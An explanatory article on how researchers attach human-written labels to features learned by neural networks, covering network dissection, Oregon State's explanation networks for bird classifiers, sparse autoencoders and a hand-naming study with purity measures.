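# Labelling what neural networks learn with human-written descriptions

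## Learned features and the two ways of labelling them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets them by training, which means running the network on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network turns a photograph into the word "airfield" or a game position into a move, and the network's file contains only the weights. To explain such a decision, people usually pick out a few quantities that the network computes on the way to its answer and describe them in words. They can inspect a finished network and describe what it has learned, or name a concept first and train the network to compute it. Both methods produce a short phrase next to a number, but they go wrong in different ways.

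### Layers, features and activations

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, such as ski resorts and airport terminals. The first layer computes numbers from the pixels, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for every scene type. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer consists of units, each of which applies one small learned filter at every position in the image and gives a high value wherever the filter's pattern appears. The last convolutional layer has 512 units. A fully connected layer combines all the values from the previous layer, regardless of their position in the image.

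A feature is a quantity the network computes from its input, such as the output of one of those 512 units. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. For a convolutional unit $u$, the activation is a map with a value $a_u(x,p)$ for each position $p$ in the image $x$.

Suppose the network classifies a photograph as "airfield" and someone asks why. A program can list the most active features in the last convolutional layer, such as units 150, 37 and 402, but even an accurate list explains nothing by itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about another image classifier, GoogLeNet, calls such entries "abstract indices". They become meaningful when shown beside pictures of what activates each neuron, where a reader can recognise a floppy ear or a dog's snout.

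Unit 150 does have a name. It responds to airplanes, although the training set had no "airplane" label, only scene types such as hangar and runway. Bau and colleagues found the name by a procedure they call network dissection. For each unit they set a threshold $t_u$ that the activation exceeds at only 1% of all image positions, and they took the positions above it as the unit's region. A separate segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a given kind of thing, drew the regions of 1,825 concepts with ordinary human names; $s_c(x,p)$ is true where it finds concept $c$. The score of a concept for a unit is the overlap of the two regions divided by their union:

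$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big(s_c(x,p) \text{ and } a_u(x,p) > t_u\big)}{P\big(s_c(x,p) \text{ or } a_u(x,p) > t_u\big)}$$

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score.

For unit 150 and "airplane", that score is 9.0%. The threshold may partly explain why it is so low. The unit's region covers about 1% of all positions whatever the unit detects, so if airplanes covered 0.2% of positions, even a perfect airplane detector could score at most 20%. A test on new images gives stronger evidence that the unit detects airplanes. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled object photographs that does not overlap with the training set, a simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

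A unit can respond to something without the network's decision depending on that unit. To find out which units the network relies on, Bau and colleagues forced units to output zero and measured the accuracy again. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed. When only the other 492 units were switched off, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results like this give researchers reason to hope that a few features can explain a decision.

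*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the objection that network dissection does not show whether a unit plays the role its name suggests. This is true of the overlap score. The removal test partly answers the objection by showing that the ski resort decision depends on those units. But it does not show whether the decision depends on them only because they detect snow and trees, or also because of other information they carry.

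A feature need not be a single neuron, either. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a classic vision network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. No short name would describe it accurately. Researchers call such a feature polysemantic. Partly for this reason, they often look for learned combinations of neurons with a more uniform meaning and label those.

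### Agents, rewards and Q-values

A classifier answers one question about one image. Reinforcement learning deals with a system that has to act again and again, the agent. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible in the long run, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

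$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

With γ = 0.9, a spacecraft that burns fuel now (−1), coasts for a step (0) and then lands safely (+100) collects a total of −1 + 0 + 81 = 80. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of this total if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the largest Q-value.

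In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the Q-values or the policy from the state, so an agent has layers, features and activations just as a classifier does. It also has a reward that a human wrote. Suppose the spacecraft's Q-value is 80 for one action and 62 for another. These values determine which action the agent chooses, but they don't show whether the other action is worse because it might waste fuel or because it might risk a crash. The designer knew about fuel and crashes when writing the reward, and can separate them into reward types, which are named categories that each have their own share of the total, so the names exist before the network does.

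### The Oregon State project

One research project planned to use both sources of words. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, started its Explainable AI program in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. According to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to make models easier to explain while keeping their accuracy high, and to help people understand them, manage them and trust them to the right degree. The test problems involved classification for intelligence analysts and reinforcement learning for autonomous systems.

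*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), by Gunning and Aha, describes xACT, Oregon State University's project on autonomous systems. Gunning was a program manager at DARPA, and Aha led the evaluation. In xACT, a programmer writes an ordinary program for an agent but leaves some decisions open, as choice points. Reinforcement learning in a simulator then trains a deep network for each choice point. The network may decide well, but it is opaque. For each of these decision networks, xACT then trains a small explanation network that reproduces the decision network's output from a few features, called x-features. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017) sets out the technique. On photographs of birds, it reduced 4,096 features to five with little loss of accuracy, according to *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

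Gunning and Aha write that the x-features are "not initially human interpretable", and the plan addresses this in two ways. Domain experts attach descriptions to the x-features. Programmers annotate the types of reward in the environment, along with other concepts, and the system embeds these in the decision networks during learning as "annotation concepts". The system then explains a decision using the descriptions of the relevant x-features and annotation concepts, and provides visual tools for seeing which parts of the input these features and concepts respond to. Gunning and Aha, writing early in the program, report no test of either kind of label. From Oregon State, they report only a demonstration in a custom-built strategy game and pilot studies of how people follow and explain an agent's play.

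*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the team's look back at its work on images, gives two reasons for not using human language at first. People and machines may not reason in the same way, so human concepts could mislead, and a network may have found something for which people have no concept yet. But some x-features merged things that a person would keep apart, and the team knew of no automatic way to measure whether people would see an x-feature as "one thing". So it had people group the x-features' visualisations by hand.

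According to Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021), the grant was $7.1 million over four years, and DARPA extended it by a year. By then the team had an interface for agents that play Tug of War, a simplified strategy game. It shows the actions an agent evaluated and the outcome it predicted for each. The designers had decided in advance what these quantities meant. That account doesn't mention expert descriptions of x-features, and the naming study used photographs of birds, so the two kinds of label seem to have developed largely separately.

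### Where the doubt lies

When people label a network after training, its function no longer changes, and the label is a hypothesis about that function. The label "airplane" for unit 150 is a guess based on a sample of images, and another image could be evidence against it. If the unit turned out to respond to sharks as well, the label would need correcting. Even a good guess tends to be coarse. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Labelling them all "floppy ear" loses these differences.

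When a concept is built into a network, its label is fixed in advance, and the uncertainty is about whether the network computes and uses the concept. Suppose the makers of VGG-16 had trained one unit to detect airplanes, using images with the airplanes marked. Two things could go wrong, and changing the label afterwards would fix neither. The unit might detect airplanes badly, which is easy to measure by comparing its output with the marks. Or it might detect them well while the network classified scenes using only the other 511 units. High accuracy on airplanes is no evidence against this second problem. Testing for it requires switching the unit off or changing its value, as Bau and colleagues did with the units for ski resorts, and seeing whether the scene classification changes.

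A network with named parts is not necessarily interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise", and that models said to have it should face the same tests as explanations added later. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives each word of a text a weight. Some researchers had regarded attention as inherently interpretable, but several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the network reaches its output.

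### Faithfulness and clarity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, while plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network, built to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, that could classify some patients as infected from a printed character on the image alone. Oregon State University, whose researchers examined the network, identifies the character as a letter "R" that marks the right side of the picture. For those patients, an explanation that mentioned cloudy patches in the lungs would have sounded sensible but been false, whereas the faithful explanation, that the network relied on a printed letter, sounds absurd.

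Readers cannot judge whether an explanation matches the network's reasoning unless they already understand the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing whether people do better at their task when they have the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers.

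Trust is no better as a measure. In many of the Oregon State team's image studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network while their ability to predict its output stayed the same or fell. This affects how to interpret results from the DARPA program, because its measures are mostly about the reader. Gunning and Aha list ratings of clarity and usefulness, the user's mental model of the system, task performance, appropriate trust, and whether users can find and correct errors. These are sensible measures of whether an explanation is useful. Users' ability to predict what the system will do, which is part of the mental model, comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because a false account of a network should eventually produce false predictions.

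Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. Researchers haven't settled how to measure this. They use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires at minimum that a check be able to refute the explanation. An explanation made of labelled features needs at least two such checks. One is whether the features drive the decision, which researchers tested in VGG-16 by removing the snow and tree units. Another is whether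 the words fit the features, as in the trial of unit 150 on unfamiliar photographs of airliners and warplanes.

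## Explanatory functions: reducing a decision to a few features

An explanation made of labelled features has to be short, but a network has too many features to list. VGG-19, the bird classifier that the Oregon State team set out to explain, has 4,096 units in its first fully connected layer, and its score for one species can depend on all of them. Even if every unit had a perfect label, the full list would be too long to read. Automatic naming, as in network dissection, saves people from labelling the units but doesn't shorten the list. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, notes that automatic naming also needs a large set of images in which someone has already marked the concepts.

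One shortcut is to keep only the units that matter most. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li tried this with Lasso, a standard method that computes a weighted sum of a small subset of inputs. The classifier's score for a species is usually between 0 and 50. With eight units, Lasso's estimate of the score was off by 3.7 points on average, and with 232 units it was still off by 1.0. A few existing units cannot replace the whole layer, so Qi and colleagues learned new features instead.

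### The explanation network

The explanation network passes the 4,096 activations through layers of 800 and 100 units to produce five numbers, the x-features. A weighted sum of the x-features must reproduce the classifier's score. Each x-feature is an explanatory function that can depend on all 4,096 activations but counts as a single reason in the explanation. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

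Qi and colleagues trained a separate explanation network for each of the 200 species, because a few features could hardly account for all 200 scores. They settled on five x-features per network after finding that extra ones didn't improve the results and received zero weight. Labelling them all would still mean examining 1,000 x-features, but a reader needs at most five to understand the explanation of any one score.

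Write $Z$ for the 4,096 activations, $E_1,\dots,E_n$ for the x-features, and $\hat y$ for the classifier's score before the classifier converts it into a probability. Over $M$ training images, training looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(v^\top E(Z^{(i)})-\hat y^{(i)}\big)^2}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k=1}^{4096}\log(1+q\,Q_k)}_{\text{partial reconstruction}}+\eta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l}\sum_{l'\neq l}\left(\frac{E_l^\top E_{l'}}{\|E_l\|\,\|E_{l'}\|}\right)^2}_{\text{orthogonality}}$$

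Here $v$ holds the weights of the x-features in the final sum. $Q_k$ is the average squared error when a decoder, another part of the explanation network, reconstructs the activation of unit $k$ from the x-features alone. The constants $\beta$ and $\eta$ weight the second and third terms, and $q$ sets the shape of the penalty. The full objective also has three terms that keep the weights small. Qi and colleagues call the design a sparse reconstruction autoencoder.

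The faithfulness term measures how far the weighted sum is from the classifier's score. Training on this term alone allows a useless solution in which one x-feature copies $\hat y$. The explanation would match the classifier perfectly but amount to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". Qi and colleagues show a milder case, in which a network trained only for faithfulness produced three x-features, of which two were very similar and only one was positive.

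Requiring reconstruction prevents the x-features from merely copying the score, because a single score contains too little information to rebuild thousands of activations. But rebuilding all of them would fill the x-features with information unrelated to the species. The logarithm in the penalty is meant to prevent this. Suppose $q = 1$ and two units have a total squared error of 10. If the error is 5 on each unit, the penalty is 2 log 6, or about 3.6. If it is 0 on one and 10 on the other, the penalty is log 11, or about 2.4. An ordinary squared error would be the same in both cases. With the logarithm, training tends to rebuild some units well and leave large errors on the rest. Since the five x-features must also predict the score, the units worth rebuilding are mostly those that matter for the species.

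The orthogonality term compares the values of each pair of x-features across the training images. It is highest when the two sets of values are exactly proportional and zero when they are orthogonal. Without this term, two x-features could respond to the same cue, and the explanation would give the reader the same reason twice.

Qi and colleagues compared the full design with simpler networks on all 200 species. In the table, "classifications unchanged" is the share of test images whose classification stayed the same after the explanation network's score replaced the original. The other two columns concern heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that activate an x-feature. The number of bird parts, out of 15 marked in the dataset, is a rough conversion from Qi and colleagues' entropy measure.

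| What training rewards | Classifications unchanged | Overlap between heat maps (0 is best) | Bird parts per x-feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 100.0% | 0.98 | about 11 |
| Faithfulness and full reconstruction | 99.98% | 0.88 | about 9 |
| Full reconstruction only | 69.28% | 0.63 | about 8 |
| Faithfulness, partial reconstruction and orthogonality | 99.99% | 0.66 | about 7 |

Without the faithfulness term, the x-features still describe the layer, but about three in ten classifications change. Without the reconstruction term, the x-features preserve the decision but overlap and spread across the bird. None of the simpler networks omits only the orthogonality term, so its separate contribution is unclear.

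Seven parts out of 15 is still a lot for a feature that is supposed to represent one reason. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* attributes this partly to the measurement, because six of the 15 parts lie in the bird's small head, where a blurred heat map easily extends from one part to the next. But the original 4,096 units also averaged about seven parts each, so the explanation network had greatly reduced the number of features without making them more specific.

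### How well five features stand in for 4,096

On the bird test images, the reconstructed score was off by 0.17 points on average. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues give the accuracy before and after for 12 species. It was identical for 11, including some on which the classifier was poor, such as the common tern at 65.0%. For the green jay, it rose from 94.7% to 96.5%, or one more correct photograph out of 57. The match was less close when Qi and colleagues applied the method to ten kinds of indoor scene, such as kitchens and waiting rooms, where 94.8% of classifications stayed the same.

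The explanation network can match the classifier's score while computing it differently, since the classifier passes the 4,096 activations through further layers of its own. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues avoid this problem by using the explanation network to make the predictions. The x-features then produce the score by construction, but the explanation applies to the original classifier only to the extent that the two networks agree.

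Qi and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted regions contain the evidence. For 30 species, they blacked out every pixel whose heat-map value was below 5% of the maximum, filled the gaps with an automatic retouching method, and ran the classifier on the results. Its accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 88.0% on the untouched photographs and 67.4% when they used a single heat map for the whole score to choose which pixels to keep. When they raised the cut-off to 30%, keeping only the bright regions, accuracy with the x-features fell to 41.0%. A person who labels a feature by naming the brightest spot may therefore be leaving out much of what the classifier needs.

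### Which features need a label

The five x-features don't all matter for every photograph. The score is the sum of their contributions $w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is an x-feature's weight and $x_i$ is its activation. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call an x-feature significant if it belongs to the smallest set that supplies at least 90% of the total of the positive contributions.

Suppose the positive contributions are 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 10. The largest supplies 60% and the two largest supply exactly 90%, so two features need labels. If the second contribution had been 2.9 and the third 0.8, the first two would have supplied only 89%, and three features would have needed labels. Across the 12 species, the average number of significant x-features per photograph ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

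The rule shortens explanations by never labelling cues that count against a species, however strong they are. The labels can therefore explain why the classifier identified a bird as a common tern, but not which cues made that classification less certain.

### Why the training used no human concepts

The loss doesn't refer to beaks, wings or any other human concept. Qi and colleagues had a general worry that human concepts might mislead or be missing, and they also had in mind networks that will work in fields where no human is an expert. A method that depends on human descriptions would fail in those fields because nobody could write the descriptions. In their retrospective, the team cites Go and chess, where people have already learned from what networks discovered.

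The drawback is that there is no correct answer to compare the x-features with. Qi and colleagues used the marked bird parts only to score the results, and those marks can show where in the image a feature responds, but not what it responds to. The loss favours x-features that are few, faithful and different from one another, but it doesn't require each one to look like a single thing to a person.

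### When one feature means "A or B"

The retrospective explains the resulting failure with six images of the same category. Cue A appears in images 1, 2 and 3, and cue B in images 4, 5 and 6. Either cue is enough for the classifier. Suppose it gives all six images a score of 10. An explanation network could reproduce that score exactly with two x-features, one active on the first three images and one on the last three, each with a weight of 10. It could also do so with a single x-feature that is active on all six. The orthogonality term doesn't penalise this merged feature, because it only compares x-features with each other. The reconstruction term might favour keeping the cues separate, since units that respond to A and units that respond to B are hard to reconstruct from one number. But the logarithmic penalty adds little loss when some units are reconstructed badly, and these may be among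 them.

Qi and colleagues found an x-feature that merged different markings on downy woodpeckers. Only males have a red spot on the head. The first x-feature highlighted this spot on males, but on females it highlighted stripes on the head and body. The second x-feature highlighted the body stripes in both sexes. In 2017 the team presented the merging as an interesting failure case, but by 2021 it described such merging as ubiquitous in many of its experiments.

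A feature that merges two cues can look like a single cue if the person labelling it sees an unrepresentative sample. A person who saw only males would write "red spot", and the label would be false for every female. "Red spot or stripes" would be more accurate, but it gives the reader two reasons when the explanation is supposed to have one. The merged feature may also reflect the classifier accurately, since the classifier's own units can respond to several distinct things. The x-feature alone doesn't show whether the classifier or the explanation network merged the cues.

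A better loss would reward purity, meaning that each x-feature represents one thing, but distances between images are a poor measure of purity. Two images can be close in pixels or activations but show what a person would call different things, and the reverse also happens. Labelling the birds by sex would solve the woodpecker case, but someone would have to know in advance that sex mattered.

### Sparse autoencoders

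Researchers who want learned features to label now mostly use sparse autoencoders, above all for language models. A sparse autoencoder is also a small network attached to a layer of a finished one, whose weights stay fixed. It too learns its features without human labels, and people or language models describe them afterwards. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form:

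$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}^\top z+b,\qquad \text{loss}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(z)$$

The vector $x$ holds the layer's activations. The encoder turns it into $z$, with one value for each learned feature, and $\sigma$ sets many of these values to zero. Each feature has a fixed pattern of activations. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's value and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat x$. The sparsity term $S(z)$ grows with the activity in $z$, so the encoder and decoder have to learn to rebuild each input from a few features.

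The Oregon State design reduces 4,096 activations to five numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has units. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers broke down a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features for their main analysis, and tried dictionaries of up to 131,072. The reason for using so many features is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. In the Oregon State design, "sparse" describes the reconstruction, because the decoder rebuilds only some units. In a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild the whole activation, it means that only a few features can be active at a time.

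The standard loss also doesn't include $\hat y$, so it produces a general set of features for a layer, and researchers have to work out separately which of them bear on a given decision. Some newer methods do take the decision into account. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate these features, lists one such method, end-to-end training, which also trains the features to preserve the network's output.

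Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies and describe several ways of enforcing sparsity. A penalty on the sum of the feature values is simple but shrinks all of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input and sets the others to zero, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature counts as inactive. Whatever the method, the reconstruction is imperfect, and the remainder $x-\hat x$ has no label. It can distort experiments. If researchers change a feature from $z$ to $z'$ and feed the new reconstruction into the network, they also delete the remainder, and the effect they see mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

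$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}^\top(z'-z)$$

A sparse autoencoder should be less prone to the woodpecker error. Its decoder adds the same pattern whenever a feature is active, so a feature that stood for both a red spot and stripes would reconstruct at least one of them badly, and the squared error fully penalizes this. But sparsity favors using one feature instead of two for things that usually appear together, and the label for such a feature should read "A and B". Klotz and colleagues list this among the known failures, along with splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a general feature has gaps that more specific ones fill. For example, a "bird" feature might not activate on penguins because a "penguin" feature activates instead.

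Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on the bird photographs that the Oregon State team had used, which are annotated with 312 attributes. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image networks, then looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity best matched each attribute. Groups matched the attributes better than single features did. All the autoencoders did much worse than simple classifiers trained on the annotations, so the networks held more information about the attributes than the features isolated.

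They then edited photographs to change one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. With TopK, the statistical match kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature in a large dictionary can therefore match a label across a collection of images and still fail to respond when the labelled attribute appears. Moderate dictionary sizes gave the best balance between statistical match and response to edits.

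### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Stability is another problem, because a label is of little use if the feature it describes is an accident of training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in the stability of the learned codes, but calls that stability "still far from perfect".

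It is also unclear whether the extra network is worth using. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss in their survey, researchers tried to control which language a model answers in. Changing the model's activations directly scored 84.5, while going through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. For a concept that researchers can name in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a classifier trained on labelled examples. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders in exploration, when researchers don't yet have a list of concepts. The Oregon State team avoided human concepts for a similar reason.

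Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool in June and presented a new variant. A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does not use a list of features. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

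The most basic challenge comes from researchers who want to return to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a language model's neurons are as sparse a feature set as the features of a sparse autoencoder. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons as they are, without training a second network to untangle them.

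If that is right, neurons may be easier to label than the Oregon State team assumed, but there are still many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. In a different model, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) had tested, keeping the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer made the predictions only slightly worse. That still leaves hundreds of neurons per layer to read for a single token, while the bird explanations needed two or three features.

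## Naming features by hand: procedure and agreement

With only two or three features per photograph, a person can look at each one and name it. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had five people name the features for 12 of the 200 bird species, including the Laysan albatross, the common tern and the black-capped vireo. They wanted to know how much of each explanation people could put into words, whether an x-feature corresponds to one human concept, and whether different people would arrive at the same concepts.

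### Sorting heat maps

The annotators worked from heat maps drawn over photographs of birds. An algorithm called ExcitationBP made one map for each significant x-feature in a photograph (one of the few that supply 90% of the evidence for the species) by tracing its activation back to the pixels. The 691 photographs produced 1,502 maps, ranging per species from 73 for the northern fulmar to 170 for the common tern.

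An annotator saw all the maps for one species together and sorted them into groups in whatever way made sense. The interface let annotators create groups, merge them, move maps between them and, if they wished, name them, for example "eye" or "open wing". Annotators could also leave a map unsorted or discard it as noise. They were told not to make a group for only one or two images, and when some did so anyway, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues removed every group with fewer than three images.

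Free sorting suits the problem because nobody knows beforehand which concepts they will need to describe the learned features, whereas network dissection is limited to a fixed list. A single heat map is also hard to name. A bright patch on a bird's side could indicate the wing, its colour or a marking, and people need more examples to tell which. In earlier research on data labelling, people worked faster and more consistently when they could compare many items at once.

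The interface separated the maps by species but not by x-feature, so the annotators couldn't tell which maps came from the same x-feature. If their groups matched the x-features, the screen layout could not be the reason.

The heat maps are a weak point. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a later paper by the Oregon State team, calls ExcitationBP "not always reliable". Heat maps of this type tend to highlight conspicuous areas such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. An annotator could therefore describe a heat map correctly and still give the x-feature the wrong name.

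### From names to a summary of the test set

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call each group a visual concept and one annotator's complete set of groups a naming. The explanation of a classification is the set of names of the photograph's significant maps, with "other" used for any map that has no name. If an albatross photograph has two significant maps, one in the group "eye" and one in the group "close wing", its explanation is "eye, close wing".

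Counting how often each explanation occurs summarises how the network recognises a species. With one annotator's names, the explanation was "eye, close wing" for 57% of the albatross photographs and "throat, forehead" for 65% of the green jay photographs. Explanations for the crested auklets were more varied, with "crown", "wing" and "beak, wing" accounting for a quarter each.

For the black-capped vireo, the explanation was "eye" in 45 of 51 photographs, or 88%. A developer might worry that the classifier will fail when a bird's eye is hidden, while an expert on birds might conclude that the eye is distinctive enough to rely on. The accuracy figure for the species, 96.1%, would not by itself raise the question of whether the classifier should rely on the eye.

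Hamidi-Haines and colleagues take the 88% to mean that the network looked only at the eye area in those photographs. The summary doesn't quite support this. The 51 photographs had 81 significant maps, but the names in the summary add up to only 51. The other 30 maps either repeated a name already used for the same photograph or had no name. The summary has no entry for "eye, other", so a reader cannot tell how many of the "eye" explanations left something out.

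### What stayed unnamed

In most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five people named a map, and the second most common was that none did. Together, the five annotators named only slightly more maps than a typical annotator named alone, so recruiting more people would probably not have helped much.

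Most photographs had at least one named map, but most annotators gave complete explanations, in which every significant map has a name, for less than half of the photographs. Much of this drop occurs because the chance of naming every map falls as the number of maps grows. If people have a 70% chance of naming each map, regardless of the others, they will name both maps in 49% of the photographs that have two, and all three in 34% of those that have three.

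Hamidi-Haines and colleagues give another reason, which makes the result look less bad. In most cases one x-feature dominates the decision, and the others are too weak to produce a recognisable heat map. Suppose a photograph has two significant x-features, which supply 85% and 8% of the positive evidence. If only the first is named, the explanation counts as incomplete, although that feature supplies 91% of the evidence from the two. A measure of coverage that weighted each heat map by its feature's contribution would probably have given higher figures.

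Some of the unnamed maps looked like noise, highlighting the edge of the image or a patch of background with no clear meaning. These maps are worth keeping, because a classifier that relies on the background may fail when the background changes. The chest X-ray network that relied on a printed letter would have produced a map like this, with a bright spot in a corner away from the lungs, and an annotator looking for anatomy might well have discarded it.

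Other maps made sense to the annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group. With about 60 photographs per species and a minimum group size of three, a cue that appears in 3% of the photographs will usually go unnamed. A larger set of photographs would help.

A third possibility, which the Oregon State team considered from the start, is that the network has found a real cue for which people have no concept. In the naming study, such a cue would look the same as noise or an error by ExcitationBP. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the highlighted region and see whether the classification changes.

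### One feature, several concepts

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues next compared each annotator's groups with the x-features that had produced the maps. They used purity, a standard measure for comparing two ways of sorting the same items, and calculated it in both directions. Let $n_{fc}$ be the number of maps that come from x-feature $f$ and that the annotator put in concept $c$, and let $N$ be the number of named maps. Then

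$$\text{feature-to-concept purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_f \max_c n_{fc},\qquad \text{concept-to-feature purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_f n_{fc}$$

Take a made-up case with 20 named maps:

| | "eye" | "wing" | "tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Feature-to-concept purity is the sum of the largest number in each row, divided by the total of 20 maps. Feature 1 is mostly "eye", with 6 maps, and feature 2 is tied between "wing" and "tail", with 5 each, so the purity is (6 + 5)/20 = 0.55. Concept-to-feature purity uses the largest number in each column instead. These are 6 for "eye", 5 for "wing" and 5 for "tail", so the purity is (6 + 5 + 5)/20 = 0.80.

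Every concept except "wing" falls under a single feature, but each feature covers more than one concept. A map named "tail" must therefore have come from feature 2, but a map from feature 2 could show either a wing or a tail.

The results for birds followed the same pattern. Averaged over the 12 species and five annotators, concept-to-feature purity was 0.71 and feature-to-concept purity was 0.57. (The averages printed beneath the study's purity tables are lower, apparently because the totals for 12 species were divided by 13.) Individual values ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 for concept-to-feature purity and from 0.30 to 0.86 for feature-to-concept purity. Purity depended more on the species than on the annotator. For the common tern, for example, concept-to-feature purity was low for all five annotators, between 0.52 and 0.62.

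Feature-to-concept purity is the relevant measure for someone who wants one label per feature. It is the share of maps for which the annotator's name matches the most common concept for that feature. At a purity of 0.57, giving each x-feature its most common concept as a label would contradict the annotator's own names for 43% of the maps. This share includes only the maps the annotator could name. If the annotator named 70% of the significant maps, the single labels would fit about 40% of all significant maps.

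Longer labels would fit more maps. "Eye or wing" covers everything feature 1 responds to in the example, but it merges two concepts, as "red spot or stripes" does for the woodpeckers. When the x-features correspond only weakly to the visual concepts, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest leaving the x-features out of the explanation and using the concepts directly. Their own explanations already do this, since each name belongs to a heat map and not to an x-feature.

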